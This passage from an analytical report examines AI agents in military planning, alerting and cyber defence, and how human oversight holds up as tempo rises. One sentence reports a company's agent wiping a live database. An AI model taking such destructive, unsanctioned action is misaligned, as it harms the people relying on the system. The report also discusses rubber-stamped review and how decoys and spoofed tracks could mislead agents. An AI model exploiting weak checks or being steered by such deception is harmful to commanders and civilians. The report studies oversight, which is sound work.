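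Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Even a viable option may need more work from an officer before anyone can carry it out. According to Breaking Defense, Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's method for producing an executable plan.

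A more informative test would have the same crews solve similar problems with and without the tools, in random order, and would count the time developers spent preparing the data. The judges would not know which plans came from software. Such a test would also show whether a crew with a good tool catches the tool's mistakes, which a contest between people and software cannot show.

### Harder tests in 2026

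In May 2026, the Air Force joined the three tasks in an experiment called MASH, which Henley describes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. One tool recommended actions against a target, another ranked the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and a third added the support they would need. Different companies built the three tools in each simulation, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. This setup would let the Air Force replace one company's tool without rebuilding the rest.

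Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool they could do five or six. This gain is far smaller than the 400-fold one from DASH-2, but it is probably a better guide to what a crew would gain because it covers a finished job instead of a list of options. Some of the improvement may also have come from a week's practice. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis of the data was "ongoing" and that the early trends resembled previous results. Neither account includes an accuracy figure.

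Accuracy matters more when tools depend on one another. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right about 73 per cent of the time. If software carried out all 13 steps and matched the 97 per cent score at each one, about 67 per cent of plans would contain no error. People could raise these figures by checking the output between steps, but this would reduce the time saved.

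The Air Force held another DASH experiment in July 2026, in which teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to Henley's official U.S. Air Force article, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Laboratory software measured the crews' performance with and without the tools as they worked. The article refers to this data but gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

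The published results have thus become vaguer as the tests have become more realistic:

| Experiment | Task | Published speed | Published quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Recommend actions against a target | Seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Ten options in 8 seconds, against three in 16 minutes | Similar to people; some options not viable |
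| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build courses of action | Under a minute, against 19 minutes | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six taskings in the time of one | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and build courses of action | No figure | No figure |

This may be partly because realistic problems are harder to score. Ohlund said after the July experiment that the team was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Experts can agree that a plan requires more fuel than is available, but they may disagree about whether to risk a tanker aircraft to save a ship.

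Simulated wars also leave out much of the confusion of real ones. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that the "fog of war" is not something "we really know how to incorporate", even for friendly forces. He hopes that AI versions of commanders and operators will help, as Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*. Niewood also plans to use the same AI tools to develop plans for both sides in a wargame. The results could be misleading if both sides share the same blind spots, because a plan might win only against an enemy that plans the same way. Niewood warned that adversaries may think differently.

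### Trials at working headquarters

DASH's battle managers work at a tactical level, far below the headquarters for which Scale AI is building Thunderforge. One of the better-documented trials at that higher level took place at US Space Command in November 2025, when more than 70 leaders spent four days using AI to help develop the command's actual campaign order for 2026. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) describes how staff first collected manuals and doctrine for the AI systems to work from, then verified the systems' output, a method one official called "AI generated, human curated".

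Four teams used three AI tools between them and changed tools on the second day. Each team looked at the campaign from a different viewpoint, such as one in which other commands supported Space Command. This was a sensible way to get to know the tools, but no team worked without AI for comparison, and Oxford's account includes no measure of time saved. It also omits the share of the AI's suggestions that staff rejected or corrected, which would have been especially useful.

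The only figure attached to Thunderforge comes from its vendor, Scale AI. In an advertisement for its e-book *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, the company promises to cut planning time by 36 per cent and mentions "real-world results" from Thunderforge at the Pacific and European commands. The advertisement does not name a study or describe the planners, the task or the comparison, so the figure is best treated as a sales claim.

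The advertisement is also inconsistent about what the number means. Cutting a 30-day planning process by 36 per cent would leave about 19 days, but planning 36 per cent faster, as the title has it, would leave about 22. The overall saving also depends on which part of the process got shorter. If the 36 per cent cut applied only to mission analysis, and that took a quarter of the total time, the whole process would be 9 per cent shorter. Even so, a saving of about a third is easier to believe for staff work than the much larger ratios from DASH, since staffs spend so much of their time on meetings and approvals.

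On a smaller scale, Corbett's team at the Army Cyber Institute is designing a simulation that commanders could use to explore options during an operation. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) notes that current command software has no such simulation built in. The team is designing its version to work with systems such as the Tactical Assault Kit. Corbett reports that early experiments revealed practical constraints as well as benefits, and he proposes a training strategy to make AI-generated plans feasible in tactical settings.

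*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) simulated ground battles and concluded that software could feasibly advise a commander during the fighting. With many processors running in parallel, the software could finish a full analysis in time for some decisions. For others, the researchers suggest an "anytime" algorithm, which can show its best answer so far and keep improving it. They had not yet settled how to group the results clearly or how the commander and the system should interact.

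Interest extends beyond the United States and its DASH partners. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes a design for software that would generate military plans, and one of its contributors heads a division at the AI institute of South Korea's Agency for Defense Development. A design shows what a military wants to build but not how well the software would work.

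### Agents for commanders

The Pentagon is fielding some of these systems before it has published comparable tests of them. Palantir already handles much of the military's targeting analysis through the Maven Smart System, according to Defense One. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) groups Project Maven with Thunderforge as tools that use language models to suggest courses of action, and distinguishes them from tools that only improve a commander's picture of events. Suggested courses of action can affect which options a commander considers. Maven's spread to every combatant command shows that commands want such a system, but not how often its suggestions are right.

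The Pentagon's Agent Network project will use agents to give commanders options and to take over some of the coordination that staff now do by hand. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Units will be able to use agents from a common network instead of building their own tools. The first uses include "predictive targeting", which presumably means forecasting where targets will be or which ones will matter.

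The Pentagon says Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself, which still leaves agents considerable room to influence the people who do. Officials describe people's role in two ways. In the press release, commanders are in charge of every decision, which would mean they were in the loop. MeriTalk reports that the department wants to keep people in supervisory roles, which sounds more like being on the loop.

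Oversight could become harder as agents multiply. A Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work directly on Agent Network told Defense One that many offices were beginning to deploy agents and that people could build their own. The official was enthusiastic but said that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. Illia Pashkov, who praised agents' speed, also pointed to a company whose agent had wiped a live database.

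Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in 2025 that fewer than 50,000 of its 3 million people used AI in their jobs, according to The War Zone.

### Agents on Army networks

In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about a dozen people who built agents for a few jobs, such as data engineering. By October, the task force had mapped out a complete Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The agents first train and operate in a sandbox, an isolated copy or section of a network, and people then gradually let them work on the Army's live network.

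Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that it gives each agent limited permissions, as it would a new human operator, and plans to relax the agent's guardrails over time. People check the agents' work every day and retrain the agents when necessary. According to MeriTalk (2026), all of the work still has a human in the loop. Eubank also said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only about six months of closely supervised work. The agents may behave differently when the command relaxes their restrictions.

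The Army's Project Griffin is meant to let AI agents respond to cyber threats as well as detect them. The Army received 108 proposals in a week and chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. The agents would analyse data from the Army's network sensors and respond within limits people have set, for example by adjusting a firewall or fixing a software vulnerability. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, wants them to act without waiting for a person to reach a keyboard.

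The Army's requirements include safeguards because agents will sometimes be wrong. According to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats*, the system must tell threats from false positives, automatically record its actions, and have a master kill switch and an undo function. Mistakes are easier to undo on a network than on a battlefield, because an operator can restore a firewall rule but cannot reverse a missile strike. But restoring the rule would not help a unit that had lost its connection at a critical moment. The Army has not yet decided which actions to allow, and Eubank asked whether "we as humans" were ready to let agents take them.

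### Why there is less evidence on alerting

Griffin builds on a monitoring system called Panoptic Junction, which Pugh said detects malicious activity about 90 per cent of the time, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. This is one of the few official performance figures for anything like agentic alerting, but without a false positive rate, it is impossible to tell how many of the system's alerts are correct. Even a complete result would be only partly relevant to Scale AI's carrier scenario, because computer networks produce very different data from the radars and cameras used there.

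The closest thing to evidence from a battlefield system is a press release from another vendor. Striveworks (2026) says its software combined intelligence from hundreds of AI systems into a single view for the Army's 4th Infantry Division at Fort Carson, Colorado. It claims this made intelligence coordination more than 40 times faster and target processing 21 times faster. The software resembles the layer that Scale proposes to put on top of existing sensors. The Army is extending the work to a second division, in Hawaii, but the release includes no method for measuring the speeds, no detection rate and no false positive rate.

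Planning tools are easier to test in public than alerting tools. Developers can invent a scenario and have experts judge the plans. Testing an alerting tool requires realistic background traffic, and militaries have good reason to hide which threats their sensors miss.

The false positive rate would still be fairly easy to measure, because the test needs no enemy. If a system monitored 10,000 harmless tracks a day for 30 days without a false alert, its operators could be about 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, provided the tracks were reasonably independent. A force could estimate the detection rate by staging approaches with friendly boats and drones. If the rate was around 95 per cent, about 100 approaches would usually be enough to estimate it to within five percentage points. Both rates would apply only to traffic and threats like those in the test, so the force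 would have to repeat the measurements as conditions changed.

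## What happens to human control as the tempo rises

In the DASH experiments, software cut the time needed to draft options from about 16 minutes to 8 seconds. Someone still has to approve one. If a headquarters takes 5 minutes to detect a threat, 16 to plan a response and 10 to approve it, the whole process takes 31 minutes. Cutting planning to 8 seconds reduces the total to just over 15 minutes, so the whole process is only about twice as fast even though planning is 120 times faster.

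Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law:

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the original time that a step took, and $s$ is how many times faster the step becomes. With $p=16/31$, even instant planning would make the process only about 2.07 times faster. Approval, which used to take a third of the time, now takes two-thirds. If detection also fell to 8 seconds, approval would take 97 per cent, and a commander could act much sooner only by cutting approval.

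Faster machines therefore create pressure to shorten the human step, even if nobody set out to weaken it. Scale AI describes people in the loop as "bottlenecking and stalling action". The human step is the bottleneck in this example, but ten minutes of thought before an attack may be worthwhile.

### Review as a queue

The pressure is worse when alerts keep arriving. A watch officer who needs an average of 3 minutes to review an alert can clear 20 an hour. It might seem that she could comfortably handle 18, but the simplest model in queueing theory suggests otherwise. If alerts arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ an hour, and she can review $\mu$ an hour, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is:

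$$W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

| Alerts an hour | Share of time the officer is busy | Average time to clear an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour |
| 20 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

At 18 alerts an hour, the officer is idle for a tenth of her watch, yet the average alert takes half an hour, including the wait, because alerts arrive unevenly and she can't use quiet spells to review alerts that haven't arrived. The half-hour figure also depends on the model's assumption that review times vary widely. If every review took exactly 3 minutes, the average would be 16.5 minutes. But real alerts tend to cluster, because one attack or jammed receiver can set off many at once, which lengthens the delays.

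In peacetime, the radar produced about 100 false alerts a day, which one officer could easily handle because each would take less than 4 minutes to clear. In wartime, it produced about 500 a day, but one desk staffed round the clock can review only 480. The backlog would grow by about 20 alerts a day, so a new alert would wait about an hour by the end of the first day and three hours by the end of the third.

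A headquarters could add reviewers. At 18 alerts an hour, two officers sharing one queue would clear each alert in under 4 minutes on average, instead of 30. Filling the extra post round the clock would take about five people. Raising the detector's threshold would also shorten the queue, but the detector would miss more threats.

Ranking the alerts doesn't let the officer handle more of them, but it changes which ones wait. If 2 of the 18 alerts each hour are urgent and the officer always takes those first, the urgent ones clear in about 6 minutes and the rest in about 33. This may be the best argument for using agentic alerting to manage workload, but it depends on the ranking being right. If more than 20 alerts arrive each hour, the officer may never reach the bottom of the list, so an agent that ranks a real threat too low has in effect dismissed it.

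Shallower checks are the easiest change to make because nobody has to announce them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls in-the-loop control the strongest and slowest kind of oversight, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping when people have too much to approve. With one-minute checks, the officer could clear 60 alerts an hour, and if 18 arrived each hour, the average time to clear one, including the wait, would be under 90 seconds. But if a three-minute check catches 95 per cent of false alerts and a one-minute check catches 80 per cent, she would pass on about four times as many false alarms.

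The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. CIGI's *AI at War* cites an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which reported that Lavender identified about 37,000 people and that officers often approved targets in under 20 seconds, despite a reported error rate of 10 per cent. Reviewing 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, compared with 1,850 hours at three minutes each.

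Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin dispute this account in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They write that the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. If they are right, the important decision came earlier, when someone chose how sure the system had to be. A careful reviewer could later only partly make up for a threshold that let through thousands of doubtful names.

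If a headquarters rejects all of these options, it has to let the system act on some alerts before anyone reviews them.

### When a supervisor can really intervene

Moving a person from in the loop to on the loop takes her approval out of the queue. She keeps real control only if she can stop a mistake before it does permanent harm:

$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{understand}}+t_{\text{intervene}}<t_{\text{irreversible}}$$

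Once the system begins to act, a human supervisor has to notice the action, understand that it is wrong and stop it before it has an effect that nobody can undo. A stop button shortens only the time she needs to stop the action, not the time she needs to notice it or understand that it is wrong.

Meeting this condition on average isn't enough. If a supervisor needs 30 seconds on average and has 60, but her times vary as much as the review times in the queueing model, she will be too late about one time in seven.

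In missile defence, the condition can fail completely. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 km away, because the Earth's curve hides it until then. If the crew wants to hit the missile at least 5 km out, they have 77 seconds while it covers the other 23 km at 300 metres a second. If tracking and classification take 10 seconds and the interceptor takes 6 to reach the missile, the crew has about a minute to decide. If eight such missiles arrive together, the crew has less than 8 seconds for each. A single missile travelling at 1,000 metres a second would leave them 7 seconds.

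Even these figures are generous, because they assume the ship waits until the last moment to fire, which leaves no time for a second shot if the first misses. After launch, a supervisor who realises that the target is a friendly aircraft has about 6 seconds to stop the interceptor, if it can be stopped at all.

Sensor retasking usually passes the test. If an agent sends a drone the wrong way and an officer recalls it after two minutes, the drone misses about four minutes of coverage. It can't recover what it missed in that time. A fishing boat would probably still be in the area when the drone returned, but a missile launch might already be over. An agent could therefore be allowed to move spare cameras freely but need approval to move the only sensor watching a launch site.

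A theatre plan gives people far more time, but they also have far more to understand. If a plan rests on 200 assumptions and an officer needs 20 minutes to check each one, the review takes about 67 hours of work, or 17 hours for four officers. They could manage that in a planning cycle of several days, but not if agents rewrote the plan every 15 minutes. Some effects also become permanent long before the fighting starts, such as when supply ships sail, an ally agrees to open its airfields, or the enemy sees the force moving. Reviewers need to finish before the first of these happens.

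### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system relied largely on automation to respond in the short time available. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a fault in the aircraft's equipment. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew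 had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

The crew launched the missile themselves, so they were formally in the loop. But the board found that their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft because its flight path was changing. Without another source of information, a minute was too little time for the crew to find the mistake before approving the shot.

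On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the battery's operators had mistaken this aircraft, too, for a missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its Patriot review in 2005. The summary described a largely automatic operating protocol, with operators trained to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view of so many radars, even a tiny error rate made a fatal mistake likely. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

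Aegis, the US Navy's air and missile defence system for ships, can also fire automatically. Its crews can set rules in advance, called doctrine statements, that specify which tracks the system may engage and how much approval it needs. A ship sailing beneath airliners can therefore use much stricter rules than a ship under attack. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* uses Patriot and Aegis to argue that a service's training and procedures affect how far its people defer to automation, even when the technology is similar.

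The larger role for people did not prevent a worse disaster in July 1988, when the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Navy's investigation supports a slightly narrower claim, that the ship's recorded data showed a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code while crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The captain, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

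A rule to trust machines more, or a rule to trust them less, would have prevented only one of the two disasters, because the Patriot crew should have doubted their computer while the Vincennes crew should have believed theirs.

### Whether people defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Until recently, there was very little evidence about how common either mistake was among soldiers.

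The largest recent test found aversion to intelligence from AI. In two experiments described in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limits.

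It is reassuring that these soldiers did not treat software as more authoritative than people, but the result is weaker evidence about rubber-stamping. If officers approved 80 per cent of strikes that analysts recommended and 70 per cent of the same strikes when software recommended them, they would show aversion to software but could still be approving many strikes that they should reject. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), which reprints the abstract, also wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew that researchers were watching. More detail is not always a safeguard either, since a persuasive explanation could raise approval of bad recommendations as well as good ones.

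Kahn and colleagues measured errors more directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly from its wings and tail. They then received advice they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

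In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures understate the bias because the AI's advice was wrong in only about half of the trials. When it was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it and the public 18.2 per cent, according to the researchers' statistical model. Cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser, human or AI, had been tested. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that it had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested. The public barely distinguished between the two.

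The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These high rates may be mostly an artefact of how the researchers counted, rather than a sign of strong aversion. They treated people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. The researchers analysed 516 cadet trials, close to the total of about 524 expected from 236 cadets, five easy rounds, and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions. The analysis therefore seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

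The experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine gave no alert. For agentic alerting, these errors may matter more than bad advice, because an officer can at least question an alert she receives.

A smaller Australian experiment found almost no effect. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had trainee officers watch video clips of people carrying a gun or a harmless object and decide whether to shoot. The screen showed a correct label, an incorrect one or none. The labels made no significant difference to 54 trainees who saw clear video. The researchers then blurred the clips for another 27, and the share of correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still made no significant difference. When the blurred clips showed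 a person carrying a rifle or an oddly shaped camera, trainees were right 72 per cent of the time with incorrect labels and 69 per cent with correct ones. Each of these two percentages comes from only a few dozen decisions, so the test could easily have missed a difference of ten points.

Civilian experiments have found much more deference to AI. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants in a simulated drone war classified ambiguous images as enemies or civilians, then heard an AI agent's opinion, which was secretly random. When the agent disagreed, they reversed their judgement in most cases. The task did not imitate real military procedures. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* also found that people's accuracy at matching faces fell steeply when the AI was wrong.

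The results may differ because some participants could check the advice more easily than others. The cadets had a guide to the aircraft's features, and the Australians could usually see the weapon. The participants in the drone simulation had only an ambiguous image, so the agent's opinion seemed to be the best extra evidence they had. If so, the military results give limited reassurance about agentic systems, because an officer who receives a summary of forty sensor feeds, or a ranking from 100,000 simulations, is more like the participants in the drone simulation. But the studies differ in many other ways, including who took part.

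The machine's reliability also matters. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Officers may therefore learn to dismiss alerts if most are false, but trust a planning tool too much if nearly all of its options are sound, and stop looking for the bad one.

Training and design could help. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, discuss tools that add "epistemic friction", meaning prompts that make operators question a recommendation before they accept it. But these prompts would slow reviews. If a prompt added 30 seconds to each three-minute review, the watch officer's capacity would fall from 20 alerts an hour to about 17. If 18 alerts arrived each hour, a rate she could barely manage before, her backlog would keep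 growing. It would be better to save the prompts for decisions that are hard to undo.

Officers' stated attitudes are also fairly cautious. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in 2023 and found that they trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal and people kept some control. But surveys and short experiments don't show what an officer does in the tenth hour of a watch with 50 alerts waiting.

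### Moving people on the loop

Scale argues that machines increasingly outpace human reactions, so commanders should supervise them rather than control each step. It adds that systems may need full autonomy for long periods where jamming cuts their links.

The missile example supports this for a saturation attack, in which an enemy fires more missiles at once than the defenders can handle one by one. No crew can approve eight interceptions in a minute and think properly about any of them. But the crew would also have very little time to veto a shot. By the condition above, they are mostly out of the loop, so calling them "on the loop" would be misleading.

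The real change is in what happens if nobody responds in time. Under an approval rule, the system holds its fire. Under a veto rule, it shoots. Shooting by default does less expected harm when

$$p\,C_m>(1-p)\,C_f$$

where $p$ is the probability that the track is hostile, $C_m$ is the harm from failing to stop a real missile, and $C_f$ is the harm from shooting down something friendly. If a missile would kill 50 people and a mistaken shot would kill 2, the system should shoot whenever $p$ is above about 4 per cent. If the object might be an airliner with 290 people on board, $p$ would have to be above 85 per cent.

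People still make the most important judgements, but they make them before the attack, when they decide how likely a missile is in a given airspace and which mistakes would be worst. Aegis's doctrine statements let people make these judgements in advance. In 2003, the Patriot batteries were using assumptions better suited to a different war.

None of this applies to a theatre plan. A commander can spend an hour choosing between three campaigns without losing to a missile in that time. Scale uses the speed of modern weapons to justify a general shift in command, but most of the decisions in its planning case study have deadlines of hours or days.

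Advocates of faster software can also reply that it gives people more time, which is true when the enemy sets the deadline. If the headquarters in the first example has to respond within 31 minutes, planning in 8 seconds leaves almost 26 minutes for approval instead of 10. Earlier detection also gives people more time. If an aircraft's radar spotted the slower missile 100 km from the ship instead of 28 km, the crew would gain four minutes, much more than they could gain by thinking faster. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* suggests that people who hand technical details to AI could, in a perfect world, spend more time on choices such as whether an attack is lawful.

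The extra time disappears if the commander uses it to act first or to take on more work. In the Air Force's MASH experiment, the reported gain was completing five or six taskings in the time of one, rather than thinking longer about each. A headquarters that wants more time for review would have to reserve it, for example by setting a minimum review time that staff may shorten only when an attack is already under way.

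### Approving every consequential act

The Pentagon says that commanders will be in charge of every decision in Agent Network, which is close to the view that a person should approve each consequential act. Human approval is usually practical for attacks on fixed targets, because a bunker will still be there in an hour. Requiring it also means that no attack happens if there is confusion or the communications link breaks.

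Slow approval can also limit violence. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they could not find or attack every target. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. If each approval took half an hour, approving 50 targets would take 25 hours, more than one desk could do in a day. That limit could save lives even when every target is lawful. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical and leaves open whether armies without such systems would destroy less.

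Approval could become a formality if a headquarters that did not want to wait cut each review to five minutes, finishing all 50 in just over four hours. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that shorter targeting cycles could make human judgement procedural instead of reflective. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a pilot who receives a rapid list of targets from a drone and fails to notice that one is a civilian aircraft.

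An approval rule therefore needs to limit how many decisions one person may approve in an hour, and officers need to be free to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding a system should not hurt anyone's career, and that training include cases in which the system is known to be wrong. The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense* considers a commander who ignores the AI's advice and then loses a battle. Punishing her would teach other commanders to follow the AI blindly.

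A harder objection is that the commander loses part of the decision before she approves anything. If agents draft three options for the convoy and never consider delaying it for a week, she can only choose among those three. Suppose her list includes the best option 80 per cent of the time, and she picks it 90 per cent of the time when it is there. She then chooses the best option 72 per cent of the time. Perfect judgement would raise this only to 80 per cent.

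*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) calls this "distributed agency", in which people and machines share the ability to choose and act. A non-military experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests how this sharing can go wrong. It used 122 questions on which the AI system had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers helped them considerably on the 46 questions the AI had got right, but gave no meaningful gain on the 76 it had got wrong. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that AI recommendations, even without a list of options, led users to demand less evidence before saying yes, although their overall performance stayed the same.

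Commanders have always chosen from options that a staff prepared, so this loss is not new. But a commander can ask a staff officer what the team rejected and why, and the officer was usually there when they rejected it. An agent could keep a record of the options it dropped, but someone would have to read it. More simply, the commander could write down her preferred plan before she sees the ranking. The face-matching researchers point to early evidence that deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduces overreliance.

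### Grading delegation

The third position is to set the amount of autonomy separately for each kind of action, according to how little time there is, whether anyone can undo the result, and how much harm a mistake would do. Applied to the actions in this section, it might look like this:

| Action | Time available | Can people undo it? | Harm from a mistake | Person's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
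| Turning a spare camera | Minutes | Yes | Low | Supervises and checks a sample |
| Lowering an alert's rank | Minutes | Only if someone looks again | Possibly very high | Checks a sample from the bottom of the list |
| Firing at one of many incoming missiles | Seconds | No | High either way | Sets the rules, switches the system on, and can halt it |
| Striking a fixed target | Hours | No | High | Approves each strike |
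| Adopting a theatre plan | Days | In part, at first | Very high | Approves it in stages |

MeriTalk reports that Army Cyber Command already asks a version of this question, considering for each task whether an agent can work alone or a person should still check the result. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, similarly wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates who qualify for each task separately, while people remain responsible for the risk. He runs his own agents as a hobby, so his experience is a limited guide to war, but the case for testing each task separately is good, because a model that succeeds at a long task can still fail at a much shorter one. He points to results from METR, an organisation that measures AI models' abilities, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second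 task.

Grading seems better than either of the other positions because it allows for human approval when there is time and relies on rules set in advance when there isn't. But the harm from a mistake can be impossible to judge beforehand. Lowering the rank of an alert about a fishing boat looks trivial, but it would be a serious mistake if the boat were carrying explosives. Small reversible steps can also add up to something serious, as when ten sensible camera movements leave one side of a convoy unwatched. The grades therefore have to cover the combined effect of an agent's actions as well as each action separately.

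Restrictions on agents are also likely to loosen, because each month without an accident can be used as an argument for giving them more freedom, even if they faced nothing difficult. Regularly checking samples of the agents' decisions would give commanders better evidence. Suppose an agent demotes 1,000 alerts a day, and an officer spends three hours checking a random 60. If she finds no errors, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the agent's error rate that day was below 5 per cent, which still allows up to 50 wrongly demoted alerts. After ten days of such checks without an error, the limit would fall to about 0.5 per cent, or 5 alerts a day, provided that neither the agent nor the mix of alerts had changed.

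## How attacks on agents and machine reactions could escalate a crisis

Checking samples of an agent's decisions reveals little about how it will perform once the mix of alerts changes, and an enemy has good reason to change it. The error rates in the earlier examples also hold only if ships are not trying to look more or less dangerous than they are, and in war they may do either.

### Misleading the agents

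Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment, fake radio traffic and double agents to persuade Germany that the main attack would come near Calais. AI agents give an enemy more ways to deceive a military, and they shorten the time between a false report and a plan based on it.

In June 2021, false AIS tracks showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate sailing to within about two miles of Sevastopol, a Russian naval base. H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News that live webcams showed both ships still in port in Odesa. An agent that checked the webcams could have dropped the alert, so cross-cueing helps against an enemy who can fool only one sensor. A more capable enemy would try to fool several at once, perhaps with a decoy that resembles a warship both on radar and in infrared. The sensors' errors would then not be independent, because the same deception would cause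 them all.

Decoys can also cause delays without fooling anyone for long. At 15 alerts an hour, the watch officer in the earlier example cleared each alert an average of about 12 minutes after it arrived. If the enemy adds four decoys an hour, that average rises to an hour, even if she correctly dismisses every decoy.

The harm to a plan depends on whether the enemy adds an alert or hides one. In the convoy example, the southern channel had a 72 per cent chance of success under expected conditions and the northern channel had 62 per cent. A false report of a submarine in the south would move the northern channel to the top of the ranking. If the north was clear, the commander's chance of success would be 10 percentage points lower than on the original route. But an enemy who had faked the submarine could predict the change of route and put a real one in the north.

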